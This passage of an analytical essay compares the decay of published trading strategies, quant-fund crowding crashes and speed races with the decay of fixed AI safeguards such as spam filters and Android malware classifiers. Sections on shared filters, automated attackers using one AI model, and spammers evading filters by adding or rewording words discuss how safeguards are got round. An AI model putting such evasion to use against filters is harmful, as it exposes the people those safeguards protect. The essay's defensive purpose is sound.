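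Work from 2025 and 2026 hasn't settled the question either. For 177 anomalies, *Out of Sample Alphas* sets portfolio weights using data up to the end of the publication year and measures returns after that. This guards against hindsight, but publication still coincides with cheaper trading. Lee warns that other causes can mimic crowding, revising an earlier manuscript that interpreted departures from a fitted decay curve as crowding.

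Chen and Welch's results suggest that recent data on large companies may be of little use for working out which anomalies publication weakened most. After 2005, among roughly the 3,000 largest stocks, the anomalies' t-statistics had a variance of 1.09. Chance alone would produce a variance of 1 if every anomaly's true return were zero, so nearly all the differences between anomalies in those years are luck. The best performer earned 66 basis points a month, which Chen and Welch's correction for luck reduces to 6.

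### Seventy-two factors and the year of publication

In *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, Falck, Rej and Thesmar (2021) asked which features of a strategy predict how much its performance will decline. They rebuilt 72 published strategies, which they call factors, and measured each one by its Sharpe ratio. The Sharpe ratio is a strategy's average return above that of a safe asset, divided by the standard deviation of that excess return. A strategy that earns 5% a year above the safe rate, with a standard deviation of 10%, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5.

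Among the 60 factors whose Sharpe ratio was at least 0.3 in the original sample, the ratio fell by 43% on average after publication. This average excludes 12 factors with lower original ratios. The decline is a bit less than McLean and Pontiff's 58%, but the two figures measure different things, since a Sharpe ratio also changes when returns become more or less variable.

The year of publication alone explained 30% of the variation in how much of their Sharpe ratio the factors lost. The fitted line implies that a factor published in 1990 kept all of it, one from 2000 kept half and one from 2008 kept about a tenth.

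Falck and colleagues combined several signs of overfitting into one score, which explained another 15%. One sign is a formula with more than two operations, which a researcher can adjust in more ways until it works. Another is a Sharpe ratio that is much lower without the 0.1% of observations that raised it most, which means the factor's success came from a few stocks. Four measures of how easily traders could exploit a factor, including the size and liquidity of the companies it selects, added only about 2%.

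These percentages describe differences between factors, not the average decline, so they don't show that traders were unimportant. If traders had cut every factor's Sharpe ratio by 40%, they would have caused the whole decline, but measures of arbitrage would explain none of the variation between factors. The measures used are also indirect, and Falck and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed important measures. Before they controlled for anything else, they found that factors that traded larger companies lost more, as one would expect if traders were responsible.

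Publication year fits both explanations. The most obvious predictors were probably found first, so later researchers had to search harder and try more complicated formulas, which raises the risk of overfitting. The formulas did become more complicated over time. The hedge fund industry also grew, so more money was available to exploit a paper from 2005 than one from 1985. Cheaper trading is also consistent with the pattern, because the US data end in 2014. About half of the post-publication record for a factor published in 1993 comes before the 2004 break, compared with none for a factor published in 2008.

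Falck and colleagues also found that performance dropped abruptly about a year and a half before publication, when early drafts were circulating. They suggest the drop may have been too fast for arbitrage money to have caused it. McLean and Pontiff, by contrast, measured the largest losses in the third and fourth years after publication. The two studies use different factors and methods, and their disagreement is another reason not to draw strong conclusions from the exact timing.

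### Evidence from outside the United States

Researchers discovered most of these strategies in US data, so other countries offer a partial test. As the previous section described, Jacobs and Müller found a reliable decline after publication only in the United States. That looks like evidence against a worldwide change in technology as the cause. Overfitting could also explain the contrast, because researchers chose the predictors for their high US returns, and the luck that raised those returns would not have raised foreign ones. If foreign returns before publication were about as high as US returns, that would be strong evidence against overfitting. Cheaper trading could also produce the contrast if electronic trading cut costs earlier or further in the United States than elsewhere.

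Falck and colleagues tested their factors on eight stock indexes outside the United States from 2002 to 2018. The typical Sharpe ratio was 11% of the original American one. Much of this gap arises because the foreign indexes contain fewer stocks, and chance events at single companies matter more in a small portfolio. One correction for this raises the figure to 41%, and another to 73%. The results vary widely by country. Under the first correction, the figure is 75% in Hong Kong and slightly below zero in Japan.

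Even a reliable figure would be hard to interpret. Most of the foreign data come from after publication, when global investors could have been using the strategies abroad. Some of the mispricing may also have been specific to American companies from the start.

### How a falling alpha can look like a steady one

*Understanding Alpha Decay* describes temporary gains that occur when newcomers push up prices. These gains make the decay even harder to date. A hypothetical example shows how large the distortion can be.

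A hypothetical strategy buys stocks that are always underpriced by two years' worth of alpha. If alpha is 6% a year, the stocks are 12% underpriced. Over the next four years, other investors learn of the strategy and alpha falls steadily to 2%, so the underpricing shrinks to 4%. That shrinkage raises prices by 8%, or about 2% a year, on top of alpha that averages 4% a year over the period. The strategy therefore appears to earn about 6% a year, as if nothing had changed, and then its return suddenly drops to 2%.

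The University of Luxembourg's *Understanding Alpha Decay with Prof. Julien Pénasse* (2022) extends the warning to popular new products such as ESG funds, which choose companies on environmental, social and governance grounds. These products may perform unusually well at first because investors are putting money into them.

This distortion affects how much of the decline is attributed to overfitting and how much to publication. If early buying keeps returns up before publication, the decline appears later and is attributed to publication, even though investors had already learned about the strategy. Repricing could also help explain why both of Chen and colleagues' groups did better toward the end of their original samples.

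### How much of the decline comes from other investors

Other investors can erode a trading strategy even if it is never published. A hedge fund might find the same pattern by mining the same company accounts, or it might have known about the pattern for years and begun trading on it only when costs fell. Similarly, a spammer might find a filter's weakness independently, or start exploiting a known weakness once new software makes it cheap. Keeping the filter's design secret would not stop either spammer. An estimate of how long a safeguard lasts should therefore include the damage from all adaptation, not just the adaptation that publication triggers.

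That quantity is easier to bound than the publication effect. If McLean and Pontiff are right, publication removed about 23% of the original return, even after they controlled for the month. If Chen and colleagues' comparison is the better guide, publication may have had almost no effect, but then unpublished strategies weakened greatly for some other reason. In the equally weighted strategies, the loss was 55% from 2004 onward, compared with 17% over the whole period. Overfitting does not explain the 38-percentage-point difference, and the most likely cause is trading by others.

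Other causes are possible. Investors may have made fewer of the mistakes that create mispricing, and Chen and colleagues cite earlier research in which the returns of mined strategies rose and fell with investor sentiment. A smaller reward for bearing risk could have contributed, though journal articles attributed only 36 of the 199 published predictors to risk.

On either reading, it seems fairly safe to say that other investors' adaptation removed about a quarter of the original return, out of a total loss of roughly half. Adaptation could account for nearly the whole loss if informed traders also caused most of the decline before publication. Publication alone plausibly removed between about zero and a third of the original return.

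## Crowded trades and races for speed

On average, a strategy loses about a quarter of its return to other investors over several years, but losses can also come within days. Crowding among traders with similar positions causes both. It lowers average returns, and when one holder sells in a hurry, the price falls for everyone else who owns the same stocks, which may force them to sell too.

### August 2007

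On August 7, 2007, hedge funds that chose stocks with computer models began losing money far faster than at any time in their records, while the wider market was calm. A week later, the press reported that some of the most consistently profitable of these funds had lost 5% to 30% that month. Hedge funds keep their holdings secret, so Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, simulated how a simple strategy of the same general type would have done.

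Every day, their strategy buys the stocks that did worse than average the day before and sells short the ones that did better. The weight on stock i is −(R_i − R_m)/N, where R_i is the stock's return on the previous day, R_m is the average return of all the stocks, and N is the number of stocks. If the average stock rose 1%, a stock that rose 3% gets a short position twice as large as one that rose 2%. The strategy earns money when the previous day's price moves partly reverse.

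The strategy earned an average of 1.38% a day in 1995, 0.44% in 2000 and 0.13% in the first eight months of 2007. Trading costs would have taken much of the early profit, but the decline is clear. If returns decay toward zero, the drop from 1995 to 2007 corresponds to a half-life of about three and a half years. Besides crowding, Khandani and Lo point to better trading technology, changes in market structure and a long fall in stock price volatility as causes. Meanwhile, hedge fund assets in the two most relevant categories had grown to more than $160 billion.

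Funds made up for thinner returns by borrowing. At a leverage ratio of 2:1, each dollar of capital supports one dollar of purchases and one dollar of short sales. At 8:1, it supports four of each, so gains and losses are four times as large. The simulated strategy needed a ratio of almost 9:1 in 2007 to earn as much as it had at 2:1 in 1998. The gradual decline in returns therefore made sudden losses worse, because a fund that borrows more can survive only a smaller fall in prices.

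| Date | Return at 2:1 | Return at 8:1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, August 7 | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday, August 8 | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday, August 9 | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday, August 10 | +5.92% | +23.67% |

A fund that started Tuesday with $100 million and followed the strategy at 8:1 leverage would have had about $75 million on Thursday night. If it had kept the same leverage through Friday, it would have recovered to about $93 million. If its lenders had made it halve its positions on Thursday night, it would have recovered to only $84 million, and if it had sold everything, it would have stayed at $75 million. At 2:1 leverage, the strategy's returns for the whole week, including a small gain on Monday, add up to an unremarkable −0.43%.

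In Khandani and Lo's explanation, a large fund or a bank's trading desk sold a portfolio of this kind very quickly, perhaps to raise cash after losses on mortgage investments. Its sales pushed down the prices of stocks it had owned, and buying back the stocks it had sold short pushed their prices up. Other funds with similar portfolios lost money on both sides. By Wednesday night, many of them had hit their own risk limits or their lenders' limits, so they sold too, and the losses continued on Thursday. Once the selling stopped, prices moved most of the way back.

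The rebound is the best evidence for this account. If the strategy had stopped working because the patterns behind it were gone, there would have been no reason for prices to recover on Friday. The losses were also largest among some of the middle-sized companies, reaching 9.33% over the three days in one group. Such funds would be most likely to hold these stocks, since the biggest companies offered little profit and the smallest were hard to trade in bulk. The same simulated strategy also showed no sign of stress in August 1998, when the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management was collapsing but far less money was in such strategies.

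Still, Khandani and Lo inferred the crowding from the losses, without data on what any fund held, and they call their hypotheses tentative. Their 2011 follow-up, also titled *What happened to the quants in August 2007?*, used transaction data to revise the timeline. It dates two unwinds to the mornings of August 1 and August 6, and finds that traders who normally buy from hurried sellers suddenly withdrew their capital starting on August 8. A lack of buyers may therefore have contributed as much to the losses on the worst days as the number of sellers did.

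### Why traders can't see the crowd

A fund that knew how crowded its strategy was could have borrowed less beforehand. But Stein (2009), in *Presidential Address*, argues that for many strategies, which he calls "unanchored," no trader can tell how many others are entering the same trade at the same moment.

An investor who buys a stock at $99 because it is worth $100 can see the remaining profit shrink as the price rises. A momentum trader, who buys stocks because they have recently risen, has no such guide. When other momentum traders buy, the price rises further, which looks like a stronger reason to buy. The crowd can then push the price well past what the stock is worth.

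Stein adds a second problem, leverage. Each fund borrows the amount that suits it best and ignores the losses its forced sales would impose on other funds. Even if each fund's choice is sensible for itself, the funds together may borrow too much and make a crash more likely.

In *Comomentum*, Lou and Polk (2022) estimated how crowded momentum trading was from prices alone. Momentum traders tend to buy a set of recent winners at once and sell a set of recent losers. If there are enough of these traders, the stocks in each set should move together more than their businesses would explain. Each month, Lou and Polk took the 10% of stocks with the highest returns over roughly the past year and the 10% with the lowest. They removed the movements that came from the stocks' industries and from three common influences on returns, then calculated how closely each stock's weekly returns followed those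 of the rest of its group. Comomentum is the average of these correlations. Between 1965 and 2011, it averaged 0.092 and ranged from 0.037 to 0.241.

Lou and Polk compared the momentum strategy's returns after the fifth of the period with the highest comomentum and after the fifth with the lowest. After the highest fifth, the strategy returned 12.7% less over the next year and another 13% less the year after. It was also more volatile and more prone to large losses.

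Stocks could move together for reasons other than crowded trading, but three findings support Lou and Polk's explanation. Comomentum had no forecasting power between 1927 and 1964, when institutions owned little stock and few professionals could have been trading momentum. In data since 1980, its link to later losses was much stronger among stocks that institutions owned heavily. For strategies that buy cheap stocks, where buying shrinks the signal, the equivalent measure forecast higher returns, as their theory predicts. Lou and Polk acknowledge that a future theory of risk might still explain the pattern.

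This crowding measurement was made before the loss, and there is no such measurement for August 2007. It forecasts returns over a year or two, but it can't be used to predict which week the holders will sell.

### The losses of 2025 and 2026

Computer-driven funds have had two more well-documented bad spells recently. Goldman Sachs estimated that such funds lost 4.2% between June and late July 2025, while US stocks rose about 8%. MSCI, which sells stock indexes and risk models, investigated the cause in *Unraveling Summer 2025's Quant Fund Wobble* (2025).

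MSCI used factors, which are traits that help explain why groups of stocks move together. Volatile and heavily shorted stocks did unusually well that summer, while profitable companies and recent winners did badly. That is close to the worst combination for a fund that buys good companies and shorts bad ones. Nearly half of the most heavily shorted stocks were also highly volatile. Stocks with both traits rose by more than the sum of the two separate effects, so a fund that had measured its exposure to each factor separately would have underestimated its loss.

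The evidence that crowding was responsible is weaker. MSCI tracks how closely stocks at the extremes of each factor move together. During the losses, this correlation fell for momentum, profitability and two other factors, which MSCI interprets as funds reducing crowded positions. But funds that sell the same stocks together should raise the correlation, at least while they are selling. The measure also covers the previous 63 trading days, so it still included April's market turmoil over US tariffs in early June but no longer did by late July, which could account for some of the fall. MSCI had no data on the funds' holdings and describes its account as "a plausible narrative."

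Unlike in 2007, the losses built up steadily over about eight weeks. The recovery was partial, and Hedgeweek (2025) reported a Morgan Stanley estimate that funds regained about 30% of July's losses in the last week of the month.

The next episode began in late June 2026, when shares of companies that supply AI hardware and data centers fell sharply after a long rise. The Reuters report *AI selloff drives quant funds' worst performance since August* (Mackenzie and Cooper, 2026) cites Goldman figures showing that computer-driven funds' gain for the year dropped from 14.4% on June 22 to 10.8% in early July. That means investments in these funds lost about 3% of their peak value. Funds run by human stock pickers lost 2.2% over the same period. Goldman attributed the losses to crowded trades.

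MSCI's *A Crowded Trade Unwinds, but the AI Growth Story Does Not* (2026) supports that reading with company accounts. AI hardware shares had gained about 106% in the year to June 22 and then fell about 20% in five weeks, though the companies' sales had grown roughly 35% over the latest year. Since the businesses seemed healthy, MSCI concludes that investors were mainly leaving a crowded position. That conclusion is reasonable but not conclusive, because share prices depend on expected future sales, and those expectations can change while the accounts stay the same.

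MSCI also reports a crowding score of 1.5 standard deviations above normal for stocks that tend to exaggerate the market's moves. If such scores followed a bell curve, one at least that high would occur about 7% of the time. MSCI measured the score at the end of June, a week after the sell-off began, and published it in August. The bank UBS provided a better example of a warning. According to Advisor Perspectives (2026), UBS said in early July that borrowing in high-momentum stocks was still high compared with the previous two years, which left them open to further selling. The sell-off in AI shares continued until late July, but one correct warning is weak evidence that such warnings are reliable.

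So only Lou and Polk's evidence shows, over decades, that crowding measured in advance forecasts losses. In 2007 and 2025, analysts mainly inferred crowding from the losses themselves, and a loss that hits many funds at once will always look like crowding afterward. Some direct measurements exist for 2026, but few were taken before the fall.

### Races between linked markets

Crowding in these examples reduces how much a trade earns, but in trades where the fastest trader takes the profit, competition has mostly reduced how long the opportunity lasts.

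A futures contract that trades in Chicago and a fund that trades like a stock both track the S&P 500 index of large US companies, so their prices should move together. When one price jumps, a fast trader can briefly profit from the gap by buying the cheaper security and selling the more expensive one. Budish, Cramton and Shim measured these gaps in work summarized by the Richmond Fed, part of the US central bank. The median gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011. If the decline was exponential, the duration halved about every 19 months. Yet the profit available from each gap stayed about the same.

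Here the first trader to arrive takes everything on offer, whereas each buyer of the stock at $99 left less for the next. Being faster does not shrink the gap. News keeps opening new gaps, so the total profit available remains while traders spend more and more to reach it first.

Budish later made a wider measurement with two economists at UK and international regulators. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) uses every message that traders exchanged with the London Stock Exchange over 43 trading days in 2015, for 350 companies. Unlike ordinary market data, which record only successful orders, these messages include failed ones, so they show who tried to trade at an outdated price and arrived too late.

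They counted a race when at least two participants went after the same price at almost the same time and at least one succeeded and one failed. The attempts had to be too close together for the second to be a reaction to the first, and never more than 500 microseconds (millionths of a second) apart. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds, though the median margin was 46 and the average was 79. These figures are margins of victory, so they aren't directly comparable with the 7 milliseconds that a price gap lasted.

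Among the 100 largest companies, each stock had about 537 races a day, and trades in races made up about 22% of the value traded. Six firms won 82% of the races. The average race was worth about £2, but this adds up to around £60 million a year in the UK. Extrapolating to the world's stock markets gives about $5 billion a year, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion under other definitions of a race. The cost is about half a basis point when spread over all trading outside the races, or £53 on every £1 million traded. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that a market design without such races would make trading 17% cheaper for investors, as measured by the cost of liquidity.

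An outdated price is a little like a fixed safeguard, since whoever posted it will lose money until they change it. In about 90% of races, another trader got to the outdated price first, and in the other 10% its owner withdrew it in time. Only about 12% of the messages in races were attempts to withdraw, so owners won roughly as often as their share of the attempts would suggest, and the 90% figure doesn't show that withdrawing is nine times harder than attacking. Most owners whose prices were under attack apparently didn't respond fast enough to appear in the race.

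### Would similar AI models make traders copy each other faster?

Some people worry that traders who use similar AI models will find and copy signals faster, and then all sell at the same time. Similarity was already a concern in 2007, when Khandani and Lo argued that funds working from the same historical data would find the same patterns, and that widely used commercial risk software would give them the same exposures. They were inferring how funds probably work, since they could not inspect any fund's models.

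AI might strengthen the effect. If fifty funds ask one of a few leading language models to read new finance papers and turn them into trading code, many of them may have nearly the same strategy within days. AI could therefore shorten the delay that McLean and Pontiff found between publication and the largest losses, though funds would still need to raise money and persuade clients. AI has much less to add in the speed races, because the fastest London traders already reacted to the exchange's messages in about 29 microseconds, far less time than a large language model needs to produce a word.

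Speed and similarity have separate effects, which can work against each other. Suppose 20 funds are looking for a signal and each has a 5% chance of finding it in any month. If they search independently, the first fund finds it after about a month and a half on average, half of them have it after a little over a year, and the last one takes nearly six years. If all 20 use identical models, they act as a single searcher and all find the signal at the same time, after 20 months on average.

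In this example, similarity delays the start of the decay and makes it abrupt. If better AI also raised the monthly chance of finding the signal to 25%, the identical funds would find it after four months on average. These numbers are assumptions, and real funds are neither independent nor identical. But the example suggests that "AI will make alpha decay faster" combines two claims that need different evidence.

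The recent losses provide little of that evidence. The 2026 episode was a sell-off in the shares of AI companies, which funds can own without using AI to trade. Neither MSCI nor Reuters reports which models the losing funds were using. A test would need records of each fund's models and positions, to see whether funds with the same model took the same positions sooner than other funds did. Without such a test, faster copying is plausible, but the size of the effect is unknown.

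### Predictions for shared safeguards and automated attackers

Many companies can deploy the same safeguard, such as a spam filter rented from one supplier. Suppose ten companies each have their own filter, and each filter has a 2% chance of a serious bypass in a given month. The chance that all ten fail in the same month by coincidence is practically zero. If they share one filter, that chance is 2%. The expected number of failures is the same in both cases, so an average would not show the difference. Shared safeguards should therefore lose performance less often but in larger steps.

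Shared filters should also attract more effort from attackers. A spammer who would not spend $80 to earn $50 from one provider would spend it to earn $500 from ten. This lowers the average too, unless the supplier uses its view of the attacks on all ten customers to repair the filter for all of them at once.

The price rebound of August 2007 should not carry over to AI defenses. Prices recovered when the forced selling ended, because nothing was wrong with the strategy itself. A bypass still works after its first users leave, so a safeguard's performance should stay low until somebody repairs it or attackers lose interest.

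A group of companies could measure the danger beforehand with a test modeled on comomentum. They would run the same new attacks against all their filters and record how often the filters miss the same ones. Filters from different suppliers may have learned from similar data and share weaknesses that their owners can't see, just as momentum traders can't see one another's trades. If the comparison with finance holds, groups whose filters miss more of the same attacks should later suffer more failures at the same time.

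The speed races imply that faster repairs may not reduce the total damage from automated attackers. If a spam filter bypass works for ten days and spammers send 1,000 messages a day through it, 10,000 get through. If the provider repairs it in one day but automated spammers now send 10,000 a day, the total is the same. A developer who tracks only the time to repair would report a tenfold improvement. In stock markets, too, the gaps closed much faster over time while the profit per gap held steady.

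Attackers who rely on the same AI model should tend to find the same weaknesses at about the same time. A safeguard might hold against them for months and then fail against all of them within days, so months without a failure would be weaker evidence of strength than if the attackers used varied methods.

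## Spam filters and malware classifiers left unchanged

Spam filters and malware classifiers provide the closest thing to a measured decay curve for a fixed AI safeguard. Researchers have collections of spam and phone apps, sorted by date and going back many years, so they can test one year's classifier, unchanged, on what attackers produced later. Most of this work is old and used much simpler classifiers than today's, but two recent studies of Android apps extend the record to 2025.

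### Old spam rules on newer spam

SpamAssassin is an open-source spam filter that checks each message against several hundred rules. One rule looks for misspellings of "Viagra" and another for subject lines in capital letters. Each matching rule adds to the message's spam score.

In 2010, Guerra, Guedes and colleagues ran six releases of SpamAssassin, dating from 2002 to 2009, on 2.2 million spam messages from 1998 to 2010 (*Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*). They switched off the rules that consult outside blacklists because some old copies of those lists no longer existed. For each release, they counted how many of its newly added rules the average message matched in each year. The count peaked around the year of release and then fell for every release except the last, which was too recent to judge. It fell most slowly for the 2002 release.

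The table shows the share of spam that matched each rule before and after the release that introduced it. The change varied widely between rules.

| What the rule looks for | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A false Outlook message ID | 23% | 1% |
| An invalid date | 23% | 4% |
| A subject line in capitals | 13% | 1% |
| A message containing only HTML | 28% | 18% |
| Illegal characters in the subject line | 1% | 5% |
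| A sender's computer with a name typical of home connections | 1% | 7% |

Spammers could fix a false ID or an invalid date with almost no effort. But many of them sent spam through hijacked home computers, whose names they couldn't easily change. That may be why the last rule kept working, though the study doesn't test this explanation.

The speed of the decline is harder to measure. The January 2007 release matched more rules than any other release on over 65% of the spam from 2006, but on less than 30% of the spam from 2007. These figures only rank the releases against each other, so the drop doesn't establish that the 2007 release caught much less spam within a year. It ranked first less often partly because the 2009 release had rules written for the spam of 2007. A message can match more rules in the newer release and still be caught by the older one.

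Detection rates are a better measure of how useful an old filter was. Guerra and colleagues sorted the messages into four groups by which releases caught them. Weighting those groups by size gives detection rates for the whole archive of about 30% for the 2002 release, 35% for the 2004 release, 80% for the 2007 release and 87% for the 2009 release. The 2002 release did poorly mainly because it caught only 7% of a new type of spam that became common around 2004. It caught 57% of the older, "classical" type, which still made up about a fifth of spam at the end of the period.

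Almost half of the spam in 2010 was of a type that the 2007 release had caught nearly perfectly. Many spammers therefore kept sending messages that an up-to-date filter would block, perhaps because they used old mailing software. Spam from these careless senders keeps an unchanged filter's catch rate above some minimum.

Guerra and colleagues attribute the fading of rules to spammers reacting to each release, which probably explains some of it. But most releases did best on spam from the year before they came out, because the developers wrote rules for spam they had already seen. A rule chosen because a trick is common now will tend to match less later even if no spammer reads it, much as a trading rule chosen for its past returns tends to earn less afterward. The timing doesn't always fit a reaction either. Spammers began to abandon one way of hiding words in HTML at the end of 2003, about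 half a year before SpamAssassin released rules against it, though they may have been reacting to other filters that caught it earlier.

*The Life of a SpamAssassin Rule* (jmason.ie, 2005), by a SpamAssassin developer, follows a single rule more closely. The rule looked for a particular format in the hidden markers that separate the parts of an email. It matched 17% of a large spam collection and no genuine mail. The rule was in the project's public code from May 2004 and went out in a release that September. The share of spam it caught held steady for those four months and declined slowly after the release, but the rule was still catching a good portion of spam in May 2005.

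The developer picked this rule to show that some rules last, so it isn't typical. He guessed that it lasted because many spammers used pirated software they couldn't update, and because SpamAssassin was a minor target compared with AOL's filters. If he was right, publishing a rule does little to weaken it until evading it is worth someone's effort.

### A spammer who pays to change a message

In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) turned that idea into a game with gains and losses. Their filter adds up evidence from each word in a message. For example, "free" raises the spam score and "linguistics" lowers it. In one version of the game, the spammer can only add words, losing 1 point for each word added and gaining 20 for every spam that gets through.

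Suppose a spam message scores 3 points above the filter's threshold and each innocent word added to it takes off half a point. Adding six words gets it through, for a profit of 14. A message that scores 12 points above the threshold would need 24 words, which would cost more than the spammer would earn, so the filter still blocks it. The cost of evasion therefore sets a minimum on how much spam an unchanged filter catches.

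The filter's designer can do the same calculation in advance. Suppose the filter gains 1 point for each correct decision, and loses 1 for each spam it lets through and 10 for each genuine message it blocks. If 4 genuine messages and 1 unaltered spam have exactly the same combination of words, a filter that ignores how spammers alter their messages should let all five through. But if a spammer would find it profitable to turn 50 other spams into this same message, the filter will really receive 51 spams and 4 genuine messages. Blocking all 55 scores 51 − 40 = 11, while letting them through scores 4 − 51 = −47, so the filter should block them. If it loses 100 points for each genuine message it blocks instead of 10, blocking scores 51 − 400 = −349, and the filter should let them all through even though its designer knows about the trick.

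Dalvi and colleagues tried this on messages from a linguistics mailing list, 481 of them spam and 2,412 genuine. With the 10-point penalty, the ordinary filter missed 94 unaltered spams. Once the simulated spammer added words, it missed all 481. The filter that anticipated the additions missed 93 and blocked no genuine mail. In another version, the spammer could only swap words for synonyms. The ordinary filter then missed 408 spams, and the filter that anticipated the swaps missed 164.

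So the share of spam the filter caught fell from 80% to zero with no time passing. The result assumes that the spammer knows the filter perfectly and the designer knows the spammer's costs. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called the first assumption unrealistic. But they also found efficient ways for an attacker to learn enough about a simple filter to evade it, so perfect knowledge may not be needed.

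Dalvi and colleagues also let both sides keep adapting, and neither side reached a stable strategy. The words the spammer added became signs of spam, so the spammer dropped them, and the filter went back to treating them as innocent. The filter's performance alternated between two levels. A simple decay curve doesn't describe this, because an old trick can start working again after defenders have stopped looking for it.

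These spam studies end in 2010, long before spammers could have a language model write their messages. In the synonym version of the game, the ordinary filter still caught 73 of the 481 spams because the spammer could only replace one word at a time from a fixed list. A language model can easily reword a whole message while keeping its meaning. A fixed word-based filter would therefore probably catch a smaller share of spam today once spammers adapted, but this is an inference from the game, not a measurement.

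### Android malware classifiers, month by month

Malware research comes closer to a real decay curve. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) trained classifiers on Android apps from 2014 and tested them, unchanged, on the apps from each month of 2015 and 2016. The dataset had about 130,000 apps, and 10% were malware, which is close to most estimates of the real share.

They scored the classifiers by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged apps that are malware) and recall (the share of malware that the classifier flags). If P is precision and R is recall, F1 is 2PR/(P + R). A classifier with 80% precision and 50% recall has an F1 of about 0.62.

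To sum up a whole test period in one number, they defined the area under time, or AUT:

AUT = (1/(N − 1)) × Σ [f(k) + f(k + 1)]/2, summed from k = 1 to N − 1

Here f(k) is the score in month k and N is the number of months. If a classifier scores 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5 in four months, its AUT is (0.70 + 0.55 + 0.50)/3, or about 0.58. A classifier that never made a mistake would have an AUT of 1. AUT is good for comparing classifiers but doesn't show the shape of the decline, since the same four scores in reverse order would also give 0.58.

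Over the two years, Drebin, a classifier that looks at features such as the permissions an app requests, had an AUT of 0.58. MaMaDroid, which models how an app calls Android's built-in functions, had an AUT of 0.32. A deep-learning classifier that used Drebin's features did best, with 0.64.

Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) extended the same study in *TESSERACT*, collecting about 259,000 apps and doubling the test period to four years.

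| Year after training | Drebin, AUT | Deep learning, AUT |
|---|---|---|
| First (2015) | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Second (2016) | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Third (2017) | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Fourth (2018) | 0.39 | 0.37 |

The deep-learning classifier's advantage disappeared over the longer period, which is a warning against ranking safeguards on a short record.

Drebin's yearly F1 scores look like a decline toward a floor, but its quarterly scores suggest the floor may not be real. An exponential curve with a floor of 0.35 and a half-life of about ten months comes within 0.03 of all four yearly scores. The quarterly scores are much less regular. They were about 0.75 for three quarters, dropped to 0.50 over the next two, recovered to 0.57, fell to 0.31, climbed back to 0.55 and ended at 0.14. That last score is lower than the 0.18 that flagging every app gives when 10% of apps are malware.

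### How mixed-up dates hid the decline

Earlier papers had reported F1 scores as high as 0.99 for Android malware classifiers. Pendlebury and colleagues found that two mistakes in testing had inflated such scores.

First, researchers usually shuffled apps from all dates, trained on most of them and tested on the rest. Malware comes in families of closely related programs, so a classifier tested on a 2015 app might already have trained on its 2016 relatives. When the classifiers were trained on older apps and tested on newer ones instead, Drebin's score fell from 0.91 to 0.58 and MaMaDroid's from 0.83 to 0.32.

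Second, some tests contained far too much malware. With few legitimate apps to misclassify, a classifier raises fewer false alarms, so its precision rises even though it is no better. One version of MaMaDroid had a precision of 0.30 when 10% of the test apps were malware and 0.96 when 90% were.

Shuffling the dates makes the starting level too high, as overfitting does in finance, so the later decay looks worse than it was. The cause is a bit different because these classifiers had information from the future, as if a trader had seen prices from 1995 before testing a strategy on 1990.

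Kan and colleagues' results show roughly how much this matters. Drebin scored 0.85 on their shuffled data and 0.75 in the first three months of time-ordered testing. By the third year, its score was 54% below the first figure and 48% below the second. Bias explains only part of the gap between 0.85 and 0.75, because the shuffled tests also gave Drebin several times as many apps to learn from.

### The record to 2025

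Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, collected about a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, leaving out 2015 for lack of data. They trained four classifiers on apps from 2013 and 2014. The classifier that did best on other apps from those two years had an F1 of 0.97 on them. Its F1 averaged 0.59 on apps from 2016 and 2017, and 0.47 on apps from 2018 to 2025. The share of malware it missed rose from under 2% to 51% and then 64%, while false alarms stayed below 3% of legitimate apps.

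F1 dropped sharply between 2016 and 2017, partly recovered from 2019 to 2022, and dropped again between 2023 and 2024. Both drops may partly reflect a shortage of malware in the data. Haque and colleagues couldn't find enough for 2017 or for 2023 onward, and F1 tends to fall when malware is scarce, for the reason just described. Scarcity doesn't explain the rise in missed malware, so the overall decline is real, even if the F1 curve doesn't show its exact shape.

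In the same kind of test on an older collection of apps, a classifier of the same type was trained on apps from 2012. Its score fell from 0.86 in 2013 to 0.67 in 2014. The decline ended after about a year, and the score averaged 0.68 from 2015 to 2018.

Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *McNdroid*, tested whether more kinds of evidence would make a classifier last longer. For each of about 860,000 apps, they recorded its code contents, its behavior when run, and how its functions call one another. With code contents alone, a classifier trained on 2013 data scored 0.92 in 2014, 0.40 in 2016–2017 and 0.36 from 2018 on. With the best combination of the three, it scored 0.93, 0.40 and 0.48. The extra evidence didn't help in 2016–2017, but it raised the score from 2018 on by 0.12, enough that the classifier did better then than in 2016–2017.

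### Drift or evasion?

Concept drift is any change over time in the data a classifier receives. Malware authors trying to evade detection cause some of it, but it also comes from new versions of Android, new kinds of legitimate apps, and new kinds of crime. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a survey by Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026), treats deliberate attacks and natural changes as separate problems. Both harm an aging classifier's performance, and most of the long records can't be used to separate their effects.

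Kamol and colleagues compared each year's apps with those of 2013 and found that legitimate apps had changed more than malware. This seems to conflict with the low and stable false alarms in Haque and colleagues' study, which they attributed to legitimate apps being consistent. A plausible explanation is that the classifiers learned the signs of 2013 malware. A new legitimate app doesn't have those signs, so it passes however unusual it is. Malware built with new tools may also lack them and pass, even if its author never thought about the classifier.

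Of the 1,380 malware families in Haque and colleagues' data, only ten appeared in every year through 2024, and most of those ten kept fairly stable features. This also suggests that the classifiers lost accuracy more because new families replaced old ones than because old families changed to avoid detection. Still, the ten survivors may not be representative, and some criminals may have started new families because antivirus products could detect the old ones.

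Classifiers for other file types offer a rough comparison. Kan and colleagues trained one on Windows programs from early 2017, and it averaged 0.80 over the next 21 months. Its score fell mainly in January 2018, when the dataset included malware chosen to be harder to catch. A classifier for PDF files averaged 0.97 over ten weeks, which is too short a period to tell us much. Attackers were active on all these platforms, so rapid changes in Android itself probably explain much of the faster decay there.

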